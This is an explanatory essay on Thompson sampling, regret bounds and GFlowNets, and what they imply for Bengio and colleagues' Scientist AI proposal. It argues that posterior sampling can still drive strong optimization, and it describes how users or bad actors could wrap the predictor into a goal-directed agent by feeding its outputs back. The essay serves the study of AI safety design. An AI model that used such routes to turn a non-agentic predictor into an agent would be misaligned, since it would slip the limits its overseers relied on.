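# Thompson sampling as evidence that posterior sampling can drive effective optimization

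## Posterior sampling, optimization and the claim about Scientist AI

In posterior sampling, a program assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses based on the data, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A hypothesis with a probability of 30% is therefore drawn 30% of the time. The best-known use of the technique is Thompson sampling, a decision rule that William R. Thompson published in 1933. It is used in problems where a program must choose repeatedly and learn from the results. Mathematicians have proved that its losses stay close to the smallest that any method could achieve.

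Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, is working with colleagues on a proposal for safer artificial intelligence called Scientist AI, a system that should explain and predict without having goals of its own. It would explain by sampling hypotheses from a posterior. Thompson sampling also samples from a posterior, and it optimizes very well. This casts doubt on the natural assumption that sampling itself would keep Scientist AI harmless because a system that samples from all plausible theories seems unlikely to push hard towards any particular result.

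Thompson sampling may be less of a problem for Scientist AI than for the loose version of the claim above, because Bengio and his colleagues claim less.

### From prior to prediction

Suppose that a new drug cures either 30% or 70% of patients and nobody knows which. The prior is the set of probabilities that the hypotheses have before any data come in: say 75% for the low cure rate and 25% for the high one. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. If two patients take the drug and both recover, the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under the low rate and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 under the high one. The posterior is the set of probabilities that takes the data into account, and Bayes' rule finds it by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling:

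P(H | D) = P(H) · P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) · P(D | H′)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. The two products are 0.0675 and 0.1225, so the posterior probability is about 36% for the low rate and about 64% for the high rate.

We can use these numbers in two ways. The posterior predictive averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the third patient it gives a 56% chance of recovery, which neither hypothesis implies on its own. Posterior sampling instead draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities, so it uses a cure rate of 30% about a third of the time and 70% otherwise. Unlike averaging, it doesn't hedge within each forecast, only over the long run.

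### The bandit problem and Thompson's rule

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions whose average rewards are unknown. The clinic faces one if it must give each new patient either the new drug or a standard drug that cures 50% of patients. Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If the new drug cures 70%, each patient given the standard drug adds 0.2 expected cures to the regret, so ten such patients add two.

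A greedy policy gives each patient the drug with the better forecast. Before anyone has tried the new drug, its forecast is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 40%, which is below the standard drug's 50%. The clinic therefore gives everyone the standard drug and learns nothing about the new one. If the new drug is better, the clinic loses an average of 0.2 cures per patient indefinitely. Bad luck can cause the same problem. In an example from *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), an agent has used one strategy fifty times with consistent success and another only twice, failing both times. A greedy agent would never try the second strategy again, even though two failures are weak evidence against it.

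Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the posterior on the result and repeats.

After the two recoveries, the high cure rate has a posterior probability of 64%, so the program draws it, and gives the next patient the new drug, with that probability. A program can also sample much larger hypotheses. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning, where actions change the situation in which later actions take place. In this version, the program draws a model of its entire environment and acts as though the model were correct.

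Thompson sampling acts on hypotheses that are quite possibly false. With the original prior, it would give the first patient the new drug a quarter of the time even though the forecast favours the standard one. Yet *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks et al., 2023) describes it as provably managing the trade-off between trying things out and using what one already knows, and cites near-optimal bounds on its regret. A system can therefore sample its hypotheses from a posterior and still pursue reward very effectively, so if posterior samplers are harmless, it must be because of something other than the sampling.

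### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) sets out the Scientist AI design, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y.

The world model should sample theories from the posterior. Its prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that theories with hidden agendas would be rare, since just ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times smaller. The inference machine should return the posterior predictive, averaging over the theories. Nobody can list all possible theories, so a neural network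 has to approximate the average, which it can learn to do partly from synthetic examples generated by the world model. The design thus contains both operations from the clinic, with sampling in the world model and averaging in the inference machine.

To train both parts, Bengio and colleagues point to GFlowNets, or generative flow networks. These are neural networks that learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a given score. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced them with drug discovery in mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a program to collect as much reward as it can, tended in their experience to settle on one or a very few good molecules. Chemists would rather have a varied batch, because the computer's score is only a cheap stand-in for laboratory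 tests and the top-scoring molecule may well fail them. So the target is

π(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′)

where R(x) is the score of object x and π(x) is the probability of generating it. A molecule with a score of 3 should turn up three times as often as a molecule with a score of 1.

The network builds its object in steps, for instance by adding pieces to a molecule. The process is like water that enters at the empty starting point, branches at each step, and leaves at the finished objects, with exactly R(x) flowing out at object x. At every half-built object the inflow must equal the outflow, and the network picks its next step in proportion to the flow along it. Training compares the logarithms of inflow and outflow along a path and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. Once the difference is zero everywhere, the network samples each object with probability exactly proportional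 to R(x). This holds even though the network can assemble the same molecule in many different orders. A cruder method that treats each order as a separate object would produce large molecules too often, because more paths lead to them.

In a 2023 talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio explained that a GFlowNet that generates theories instead of molecules, with prior times likelihood as the score, should learn to sample from the posterior. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried such methods only on narrow domains with short theories and had not yet shown that they scale.

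A GFlowNet can also miss good objects that it never generates in training. Rector-Brooks and colleagues, some of them at Mila, the Montreal AI institute where Bengio also works, used a version of Thompson sampling to choose which objects a GFlowNet should train on. They gave the network several output heads, treated the heads as a rough posterior over policies, and used one drawn at random to build each complete object. On strings of 120 bits, their method found 60% more of the high-scoring patterns than three simpler ways of exploring did. The search runs entirely inside the computer and is meant to make the sampler match its target distribution, so it is not evidence that Scientist AI would steer anything in the world. It does show that people who build posterior samplers value Thompson sampling as an efficient way to search.

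### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. The third pillar, goal-directedness, matters most to their argument. They define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal.

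They give a chess program as an example of a goal-directed system, because it prefers winning to losing. They don't count a classifier that learns by ordinary log-likelihood (it adjusts itself to make the observed labels as probable as possible) as goal-directed, because they regard that objective as a natural consequence of making observations. If one class is given double weight for no reason in the data, the classifier does have a preference. A language model that has only learnt the distribution of human text has no preference, though they add that suitable code around it can use it in a goal-directed way.

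They hold that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. For safety, they target two. Scientist AI should have no goal-directedness, and its only "actions" should be probability estimates.

A further reason is that every query has a single correct answer. The prior and the data determine the posterior, which determines the probability of Y given X. A perfectly trained system would therefore be unable to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues list exceptions. If a question assumes something impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero and any answer counts as correct, so they want the system to refuse contradictory questions. A forecast that influences its own outcome may have several answers, each of which would come true once announced, so they suggest asking about a hypothetical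 world in which the output has no influence. A real network will also only approximate the correct answer, however long it trains.

This is a sensible argument against hidden discretion. They do not offer it as an argument against optimization, and it would be a poor one. Thompson sampling has no discretion either, yet it still leads the clinic to the better drug. Given the posterior, the next patient gets the new drug with a probability of 64%, and nothing in the rule can change that probability.

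The last reason is that Scientist AI should start afresh with each query, so that two identical queries get the same result. Bengio and colleagues think an agent needs a persistent state in which to keep its goals and its picture of its own situation. But Scientist AI lacks such a state only as long as the people using it don't supply one. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query would be a way to convert it into an agent.

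### Matching and maximizing

Bengio and colleagues come closest to a claim about optimization strength in an analogy between learning from data and pursuing reward. In their analogy, maximum likelihood can settle on any single explanation that fits the data best, just as reward maximization can converge on any one policy that does well. The Bayesian approach instead covers all the plausible explanations, just as reward matching, which GFlowNets use, looks for all the ways in which the reward can be high.

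In context, the analogy is about overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. A learner that has settled on the other theory will predict that the action is safe. A Bayesian forecast averages the two theories' predictions and so assigns a substantial probability to harm. This advantage matters a good deal if the system is meant to veto dangerous actions.

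However, this advantage comes from averaging over the posterior, and a single draw lacks it. Half the time the draw would be the harmless theory, and anyone who acted on it alone would be as overconfident as the maximum-likelihood learner. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw every round. The safety benefit that Bengio and colleagues describe therefore belongs to the posterior predictive and does not automatically extend to other procedures that use a posterior.

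The distinction between matching and maximizing is also not sharp. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues note that raising the score to a power makes a GFlowNet more selective. If two objects have scores of 3 and 1, matching gives the better one 75% of the draws. Squaring the scores increases its share to 90%, and raising them to the tenth power increases it to more than 99.99%, which for practical purposes is maximization. The 2025 paper likewise remarks that changing this "temperature" can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimization machines.

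### Three meanings of "non-optimizing"

Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI "non-agentic". They also describe learning, planning and reasoning as optimization problems, and nobody at LawZero maintains that the system would involve no optimization of any kind. Someone who takes "non-agentic" to mean that the system "does not optimize" could have any of three claims in mind, and Thompson sampling bears on them very differently.

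Bengio and colleagues clearly hold the training claim, which is that nothing selects the sampler for the effects of its outputs. In 2025 they proposed a fixed training objective with a static dataset and no feedback loop with the outside world, so that training changes only the network's internal parameters. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues require that the learned estimator and every update to it stay the same whatever utility function is applied to the downstream effects of its predictions. In LawZero's simpler wording, the predictor gets no incentive to influence what happens next. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a formal safety argument on this property, which they call consequence-invariant training.

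Thompson sampling does not refute the training claim, but it shows the claim's limits. In the clinic, Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and the observed recoveries, and nobody chooses a posterior for the cures it will bring about. The clinic still optimizes, because it uses the posterior to choose treatments.

The spreading claim is that sampling optimizes less strongly than maximizing because it distributes probability over many options. Bengio and colleagues rely on this claim without quite stating it, both in their analogy with reward matching and in their discussion of whether Scientist AI might come to behave like a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated environment. One of their answers to that question is that Scientist AI maintains many hypotheses at once instead of a single reward-maximizing policy.

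The spreading claim is true when comparing a sampler and a maximizer with the same scores. But it is less reassuring when the posterior is narrow, and data narrow the posterior quickly. If the clinic has treated twenty patients with the new drug and fourteen have recovered, the high cure rate has a posterior probability of about 99.7%, so a sampler will behave almost exactly like someone who always picks the most probable hypothesis.

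The decision claim is that a system which makes its decisions by posterior samples does not optimize strongly. Thompson sampling is a flat counterexample, so it would be a serious problem for LawZero if its researchers had made this claim. They have not, and several passages point the other way:

- In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action.
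- They added that a user might do something similar inadvertently, with a program that keeps asking what an agent would do and then does it.
- On requests for plans, they worried that "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization".
- The abstract of the 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not preclude the use of the predictor as part of an agentic system.

People who believed the decision claim would have had no reason to write any of this. Bengio had already gone further in an earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where he planned to get actions from the same posterior that would be used to reject unsafe ones.

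Critics of the proposal have also focused on the gap between predicting and deciding, but with other arguments. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* grants that the non-agency argument may hold for the bare predictor, but objects that no theorem about a training objective can stop somebody from building an agent around it. Preventing that is a matter of governance. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that if someone asks the system how to cure cancer, it will return a series of steps, one of which might be to build an agent. The same critic doubts that any system can learn what causes what without taking actions, which is a worry more about the design's usefulness than its safety. No published text appears to bring Thompson sampling into the dispute, so Bengio and his colleagues have had no such objection to answer. Any conclusion about Scientist AI that rests on Thompson sampling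 is therefore an inference from two separate literatures.

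## The steps of Thompson sampling and what each contributes

Thompson devised his rule for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Researchers largely ignored it for about eighty years, though a few reinvented it independently, until two influential articles on its practical performance revived interest. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used it since. The rule has few enough parts that we can work out what each contributes by removing them one at a time.

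### The algorithm for yes/no rewards

In the clinic example the new drug had only two possible cure rates. More often a success rate could be anything between 0 and 1, and the most convenient posterior is then a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives a success rate x a probability density proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

The Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and narrows as a and b grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it makes every success rate equally plausible. The distribution is also easy to update. If an arm's success rate is x, a success has likelihood x and a failure has likelihood 1 − x, so multiplying by the likelihood adds one to a after a success or to b after a failure. The program therefore only needs to store two numbers for each arm. For example, an arm that starts at Beta(1, 1) and then has 30 successes and 10 failures ends up at Beta(31, 11).

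Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, start every arm at Beta(1, 1). Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a success rate for each arm at random from that arm's posterior.
2. Find the arm with the highest drawn rate.
3. Play that arm.
4. Observe whether it succeeds.
5. Add one to the arm's first counter after a success, or to its second after a failure.

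The draws in step 1 together form one hypothesis about all the arms. Step 2 is the maximization step. Steps 3 to 5 provide feedback, because the updated counters affect the next draws.

Russo and colleagues present Thompson sampling beside a greedy algorithm that differs in one line. Thompson sampling draws each arm's success rate from the posterior, while the greedy algorithm uses the posterior mean, a/(a + b). Both then pick the arm with the highest value.

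Thompson sampling draws a success *rate* for each arm, though this step is often misread as drawing an outcome. Suppose the true rates are 0.7 and 0.4 and a program has learnt them exactly. If it simulated one success or failure per arm, chose the arm with the better result and settled ties with a coin, it would still choose the worse arm 35% of the time. (The worse arm alone succeeds in 12% of cases, and it wins half of the 46% that are ties.) More data would not reduce this error, because a single outcome is random even when the rate is known. Drawing rates avoids the problem because uncertainty about a rate shrinks as data accumulates. With enough data, the drawn rates settle close to 0.7 and 0.4, and the program nearly always chooses the better arm.

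### Choosing by the probability of being best

Thompson sampling has a second definition that mentions no draw. In each round, it chooses every arm with the posterior probability that this arm is the best one:

P(aₜ = a | H) = P(a* = a | H)

Here H is the history of actions and rewards so far, aₜ is the arm the program chooses in round t, and a* is the arm that really is best. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) starts from this version, then introduces the version with the draw and proves in two lines that the two are the same algorithm.

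The proof is short. The posterior gives the probability that each hypothesis is true given the data, and the program draws its hypothesis from that posterior. Given the data, the best arm under the draw therefore has the same distribution as the best arm under the truth. In the clinic example, the new drug had a 64% probability of being better, so the program had a 64% probability of choosing it.

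With many arms, the probability that each one is best can be hard to calculate. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, note that practical programs don't calculate it. These programs draw a hypothesis from the posterior and choose the best action under it, so they choose each action with the posterior probability that it is best.

An arm's probability of being the best is very different from its expected reward. In an example from Russo and colleagues, a program has tried two arms a thousand times each and estimates their success rates at about 60% and 40%. It has barely tried a third arm, which it also estimates at 40%. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. The second and third arms have the same expected reward, but only the third could plausibly be the best, so it is the only one of the two worth trying.

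### An untried arm

Suppose arm A has the posterior Beta(31, 11) from above and nobody has tried arm B, which is still at Beta(1, 1). The posterior mean is about 74% (31/42) for A and 50% for B. A greedy program would keep playing A unless A's results became much worse.

Thompson sampling will often try B. If the draw for A is x, a draw from B's flat distribution exceeds it with probability 1 − x. Averaging over the possible draws for A gives 1 − 31/42 = 11/42, so the program chooses B about 26% of the time. Agrawal and Goyal observe the same effect, which complicates their analysis. While the better of two arms remains untried, the worse one gets the higher draw with a probability close to its own success rate, however much data the program has on it.

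The first trial of B changes the odds a good deal. After a success, the chance of choosing B again rises to 45%. After a failure it drops to 7%, and after a second failure to 2%. If B fails ten times in a row its posterior is Beta(1, 11), and the chance is

(11/42) · (12/43) · (13/44) · … · (21/52) ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million.

If A's posterior stayed as it is and B kept failing, the average wait would be 14 rounds for B's second trial, 46 for its third and 149 for its fourth. Each failure roughly triples the wait, so the program would take more than 100,000 rounds to reach ten failures by itself. It never rules B out completely, but it soon tries B so rarely that it loses very little reward by doing so.

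A common alternative to Thompson sampling explores less efficiently. It plays the greedy choice in most rounds and a random arm in a fixed share of them. Russo and colleagues object that this method can never rule out an arm. In their three-arm example, it would keep testing the hopeless second arm as often as the uncertain third.

### Removing one step at a time

Suppose a program chooses between two arms, with true success rates of 0.7 and 0.4, for 10,000 rounds. Each play of the worse arm adds 0.3 to the regret, so a program that always chose it would have a total regret of 3,000.

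| Rule | Share of rounds on the worse arm | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Choose uniformly at random | 50% | 1,500 |
| Draw and maximize, but never update from Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1,500 |
| Choose in proportion to the true success rates | 36% | 1,091 |
| Full Thompson sampling (from a formula) | about 0.5% | about 14 |

The last figure does not come from a simulation. It is the leading term of an asymptotic formula for the lowest achievable regret, which Thompson sampling attains in the long run when rewards are yes or no:

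(0.3 / 0.192) · ln 10,000 ≈ 14

The 0.192 measures how easy it is to distinguish a success rate of 0.4 from one of 0.7 using data. The formula omits terms that matter less as the number of rounds grows, so the actual average over 10,000 rounds could differ noticeably from the formula's estimate, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than seventy to change the ranking.

The second row shows the program without the feedback loop. It still samples from a posterior and picks the arm that looks best under the sample, but with two flat posteriors this means choosing at random. A more informative posterior would help, though not necessarily by much. If the program stopped updating in the situation above, with A at Beta(31, 11) and B untried, it would play B in 26% of later rounds regardless of the results. With true rates of 0.7 and 0.4, it would lose about 790 successes compared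 with always playing A.

However, a program needs the feedback loop only to learn what it doesn't already know. Suppose that someone else has already tried each arm forty times, with 28 successes for the better one and 16 for the worse. A program that draws a success rate for each arm from the resulting posteriors and picks the arm with the higher draw will choose the worse arm less than 1% of the time, even if it never learns anything more. A program can therefore optimize well from a fixed dataset, but only if the data already show which action is best.

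The third row shows the program without the maximization step. The program is given both exact success rates and chooses the arms in proportion to them, 0.7 to 0.4. It therefore plays the worse arm 36% of the time (0.4/1.1) for as long as it runs. A program that had to learn the rates would eventually play the worse arm just as often. A GFlowNet would also behave this way if each arm's score were its success rate.

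Thompson sampling chooses each arm in proportion to its probability of being the best. For a mediocre arm, that probability falls towards zero as evidence accumulates, so the arm is chosen less and less often. Sampling in proportion to reward is also random, but it would give a mediocre arm the same share of choices indefinitely, because the arm continues to yield mediocre rewards.

As with a GFlowNet, raising the scores to a high power can substitute for maximization. If the program in the third row used the tenth power of each success rate, the worse arm's share would drop to about 0.4% and the regret to about 11. This is lower than Thompson sampling's regret only because the program is given the true rates from the start. Its regret would eventually exceed Thompson sampling's because it never entirely stops choosing the worse arm.

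### Without the draw

The greedy algorithm keeps the maximization step and the feedback loop and removes only the posterior draw. Removing the draw does less harm than removing either of the other steps, but the algorithm can still perform very badly without it.

Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each algorithm ten thousand times for a thousand rounds. By the final round, Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the great majority of runs. The greedy algorithm sometimes got stuck on a worse arm, as the greedy clinic did on the standard drug. If it plays the worst arm first and succeeds twice, that arm's posterior mean rises to 75%. With more plays, the mean settles at the true value of 70%, still above the 50% for the two untried arms.

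With success rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the same thing can happen if the better arm has bad luck at the start. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the best arm fails on its first trial and another arm succeeds. If a program compares plain averages, the better arm's average is then zero, and the other arm's average always stays above zero. This case has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and leads to a regret of nearly 3,000, so it adds about 360 to the expected regret.

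A program that compares posterior means is a little more robust, because the flat prior pulls extreme results towards the middle. After the same bad start, the better arm has a posterior mean of 1/3 and the worse arm 2/3. The worse arm's mean then drifts towards 0.4 as the program keeps playing it. In about 56% of cases it drops to 1/3 at some point, and the program can return to the better arm. In the other 44% it never drops that far, so the probability of getting stuck permanently in this way is about 5%, and the expected loss is about 160. Other ways of getting stuck add to that loss, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

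More initial data would not remove the problem. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first general proof that greedy choice fails. In their model, customers arrive one by one, read all the earlier reviews and buy whichever of two products looks better. If the products are close in quality, the probability that all the customers buy the worse one falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial reviews. So a hundred times as many reviews may make this failure only ten times less likely. The result also covers customers who hold beta posteriors and choose the product with the higher posterior mean.

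*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* calls this kind of failure typical when a program chooses among separate arms. But it notes that greedy algorithms can do very well when the circumstances vary enough from one decision to the next, because that variation provides the exploration.

It is also possible to repair the greedy algorithm without introducing any sampling. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, give every arm an invented record before the start. With S real successes in N real trials, an arm's score is

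(S + α) / (N + β)

where α is the number of invented successes and β the number of invented trials. If both are five, an untried arm has a score of 1 and a single failure lowers it only to 0.83, so one piece of bad luck is no longer enough to eliminate a good arm. The probability of getting stuck falls exponentially as the invented record grows, but the program also takes longer to drop the bad arms. Zhou and colleagues chose α and β to balance the two costs, and in their experiments the result consistently matched or beat Thompson sampling. In theory their algorithm must lose eventually, because some small chance of getting stuck always remains, but over any realistic number of rounds that may not matter.

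Other programs explore differently. One well-known family adds a bonus to each arm's estimate that shrinks as the arm gets more trials, then picks the arm with the highest total. Banihashem and colleagues mention an even simpler rule, which chooses between two arms by coin toss while their confidence intervals (the ranges of success rates that fit the data) overlap, and picks the arm with the higher interval once they separate. With wide enough intervals, this rule's regret is also of the lowest possible order.

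The draw from the posterior is the most obvious similarity between Thompson sampling and Scientist AI, but it is also the easiest step to replace. It keeps the program testing arms that might be best. Several other methods do the same, so replacing the draw with one of them would not necessarily weaken the optimizer.

### Where the goal comes in

With yes/no rewards, what the program observes and what it wants are the same thing, which makes it hard to see what each step is responsible for. Russo and colleagues separate them in their general version of the algorithm. An action x leads to an outcome y, and a function r(y) gives the reward for that outcome. The program draws a hypothesis θ from the posterior and chooses

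x = argmax E[r(y) | x, θ]

which means the action with the highest expected reward if θ is true. It then updates the posterior on y.

Only the maximization step uses the reward function r, so one could reverse the goal without changing the hypotheses, the draw, or the Bayesian update. If a clinic's program chose the drug with the *lowest* drawn cure rate in each round, it would select each drug with the posterior probability that it is the worse one, and would converge on the worse drug just as the original program converges on the better one.

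*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that once the full history of actions and rewards is fixed, the posterior is the same whichever algorithm produced that history. Two programs with opposite goals would end up with identical beliefs if they happened to try the same drugs on the same patients and got the same results. In practice their histories would soon diverge, since each would mostly test the drugs that suited its own goal. The goal therefore affects the posterior only through the choice of which data to collect.

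The maximization step can require a large search. In another example from the tutorial, a commuter wants to find the fastest way to work through a road network with 184,756 possible routes. The program keeps a posterior for the average travel time on each stretch of road. Every morning it draws one travel time per stretch and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path, to find the fastest route given those times. The posterior covers only travel times. The routes and the goal of arriving early come from separate code, which would work equally well with travel times from any other source.

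Because its choices depend on the maximization step, Thompson sampling gathers information only when doing so may increase reward, which makes it poorly suited to learning for its own sake. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) considers an experimenter who only wants to identify the best arm and doesn't care about the rewards along the way. Once one arm has a 95% probability of being the best, Thompson sampling tries the others only about once in every 20 rounds, so raising that probability to 99% takes a very long time. The paper modifies the algorithm so that it doesn't play the same arm too often, which gives up some reward to learn faster.

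## Why Thompson sampling achieves near-optimal regret

A program can't learn that an arm is bad without playing it, so every learning method has some regret. The right standard for Thompson sampling is therefore the lowest regret any method could achieve.

### The lowest achievable regret

The statisticians Lai and Robbins found this minimum in 1985 for methods whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, the number of rounds, whatever the arms' success rates are. This condition excludes a program that always plays arm A, which would have no regret when A is the best arm.

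Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, restate the result for yes/no rewards. In the long run, the expected number of times a method plays a worse arm a must be at least about

ln T / d(μₐ, μ*)

where μₐ is that arm's true success rate and μ* is the best arm's. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast data from an arm with success rate p rule out the rate q:

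d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Each play of arm a costs Δₐ = μ* − μₐ, so the minimum regret is about

Σ Δₐ / d(μₐ, μ*) · ln T

with the sum running over all the worse arms. For success rates of 0.4 and 0.7, d is 0.192, which gives the regret of about 14 in the previous section. In 10,000 rounds, a program has to play the worse arm about 48 times.

A rough argument explains why regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Suppose an arm appears to have a success rate of 0.4 but has been unlucky and is actually better than an arm with a rate of 0.7. A program that gives up on it will lose reward in nearly all the remaining rounds, so to keep regret low it must limit the probability of this mistake to about one in T. If the arm's true rate is 0.4, each play makes the data favour 0.4 over 0.7 by a further factor of about 1.21 on average. After 48 plays the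 factor is about 10,000, which is enough for 10,000 rounds. Ten times as many rounds would require only about 12 more plays.

### Proofs for Thompson sampling

Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling reaches this minimum for yes/no rewards if every arm starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior. Its regret is at most the Lai–Robbins amount times a factor as close to one as we like, plus terms that become negligible as T grows. This answered a question that had been open since Thompson's 1933 paper. Agrawal and Goyal had already shown that the regret grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant.

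The usual proof for bandit methods relies on the best arm's score almost never falling below its true success rate, which holds for most good methods because they score each arm optimistically. The proof fails for Thompson sampling because a draw for the best arm falls below the true rate about half the time, even with plenty of data. Kaufmann and colleagues instead showed that the program is very unlikely to go long without playing the best arm. Once it has played that arm often, the posterior is narrow and a low draw is only slightly too low.

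The Lai–Robbins formula predicts regret poorly when two arms have nearly equal success rates. With rates of 0.70 and 0.69, it gives a regret of about 390 over 10,000 rounds, but playing the worse arm every time would give a regret of only 100. The formula describes regret over the long run, and 10,000 rounds is too few for it to be accurate when the arms are this close.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, filled this hole. They proved that with K arms, regret is at most a constant times

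√(K · T · ln T)

for every set of success rates, however small the gaps between them. No method can guarantee less than a constant times √(KT), so Thompson sampling is within a factor of order √(ln T) of the best possible guarantee.

The square root comes from the size of gap that is hardest to handle. Detecting a gap of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² plays of each arm. If Δ is much smaller than √(K/T), the program will never detect it, but it also loses little by choosing the wrong arm. If Δ is much larger, the program soon finds the better arm. The worst case is a gap near √(K/T), which is about 0.014 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

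The proof compares the chance of playing a bad arm with the chance of playing the best one. Let p be the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds a threshold set between the two arms' true rates. As long as the bad arm's average and draw are close to its true rate, the program plays the bad arm at most (1 − p)/p times as often as the best arm. Each play of the best arm narrows its posterior, so p approaches one exponentially fast and the ratio falls towards zero. Even after a run of poor results from the best arm, p is still positive, so the program eventually plays it again.

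The restriction to yes/no rewards is easy to lift. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard trick of converting a reward between 0 and 1 into a biased coin toss. A reward of 0.3, for example, counts as a success with 30% probability and as a failure otherwise.

Researchers have since extended the results to many variants. *MINTS* (Wang, 2026) puts a prior only on which arm is best, rather than on all the success rates, and still matches the Lai–Robbins constant. But the guarantees don't carry over to every setting. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Thompson Sampling in Sleeping Semi-Bandits* (2026) studies programs that choose up to m of the currently available arms at once. In this setting, a standard Gaussian version of Thompson sampling can have regret about √m times higher than necessary, or about five times higher if m is 25. Using one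 shared random draw for all the arms removes the extra factor.

### Bayesian and worst-case regret

Agrawal and Goyal's bound holds for any fixed success rates, including the least favourable ones, so it limits worst-case regret. Bayesian regret is the average regret over problems drawn from the prior. If a program has a regret of 10 on problems with a total prior probability of 99% and 5,000 on the other 1%, its worst-case regret is 5,000 but its Bayesian regret is about 60.

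Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most

14 · √(K · T)

for any prior over reward distributions between 0 and 1. For some priors, every method has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. Thompson sampling therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of arms and rounds, without the extra logarithm. The constants are far apart, however. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is 1,980 and the lower bound is 7.

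Each type of guarantee is more general in one respect. Agrawal and Goyal cover every problem but assume a particular, convenient prior, while Bubeck and Liu allow any prior, including one in which the arms are related, but limit only the regret averaged over that prior. Russo and Van Roy point out that a Bayesian bound still limits how often regret is high. Because regret can't be negative, the prior probability of a problem on which it exceeds ten times the average is at most 10%. This is reassuring only if the prior is reasonable, which a later section examines.

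Researchers often have only the Bayesian guarantee. *DARTS* (2026), which applies Thompson sampling to experiments with a limited budget, gives an upper bound on Bayesian regret and leaves the corresponding worst-case bound to future work.

With a good prior, Thompson sampling can also have lower regret than the Lai–Robbins minimum. Bubeck and Liu consider a two-armed problem where both average rewards are known, but not which arm has which. Their version of Thompson sampling has a regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, however many rounds it plays. Lai and Robbins assumed that the only way to rule out a better arm is to try it. That assumption doesn't hold here, because good results from one arm are also evidence that the other is worse.

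### The chosen arm and the best arm

These theorems show that Thompson sampling works, but their calculations can make it hard to see why. Russo and Van Roy found a much shorter argument for the Bayesian case. It starts from the fact that the program chooses each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is best.

Let f(a) be the true average reward of arm a, A the arm that the program chooses, and A* the best arm. An upper confidence bound U(a) is a number computed from the past data that is very likely to be at least f(a). Given the data, A and A* have the same distribution, and U is fixed, so U has the same expected value at both:

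E[U(A)] = E[U(A*)]

In the earlier example with an untried arm, the program chose arm A with probability 74% and arm B with probability 26%, which were also their probabilities of being best. Suppose the upper bounds are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The expected upper bound is then about 0.93 for both the chosen arm and the best arm.

Because these two expected values are equal, we can subtract one and add the other without changing the expected regret of the round:

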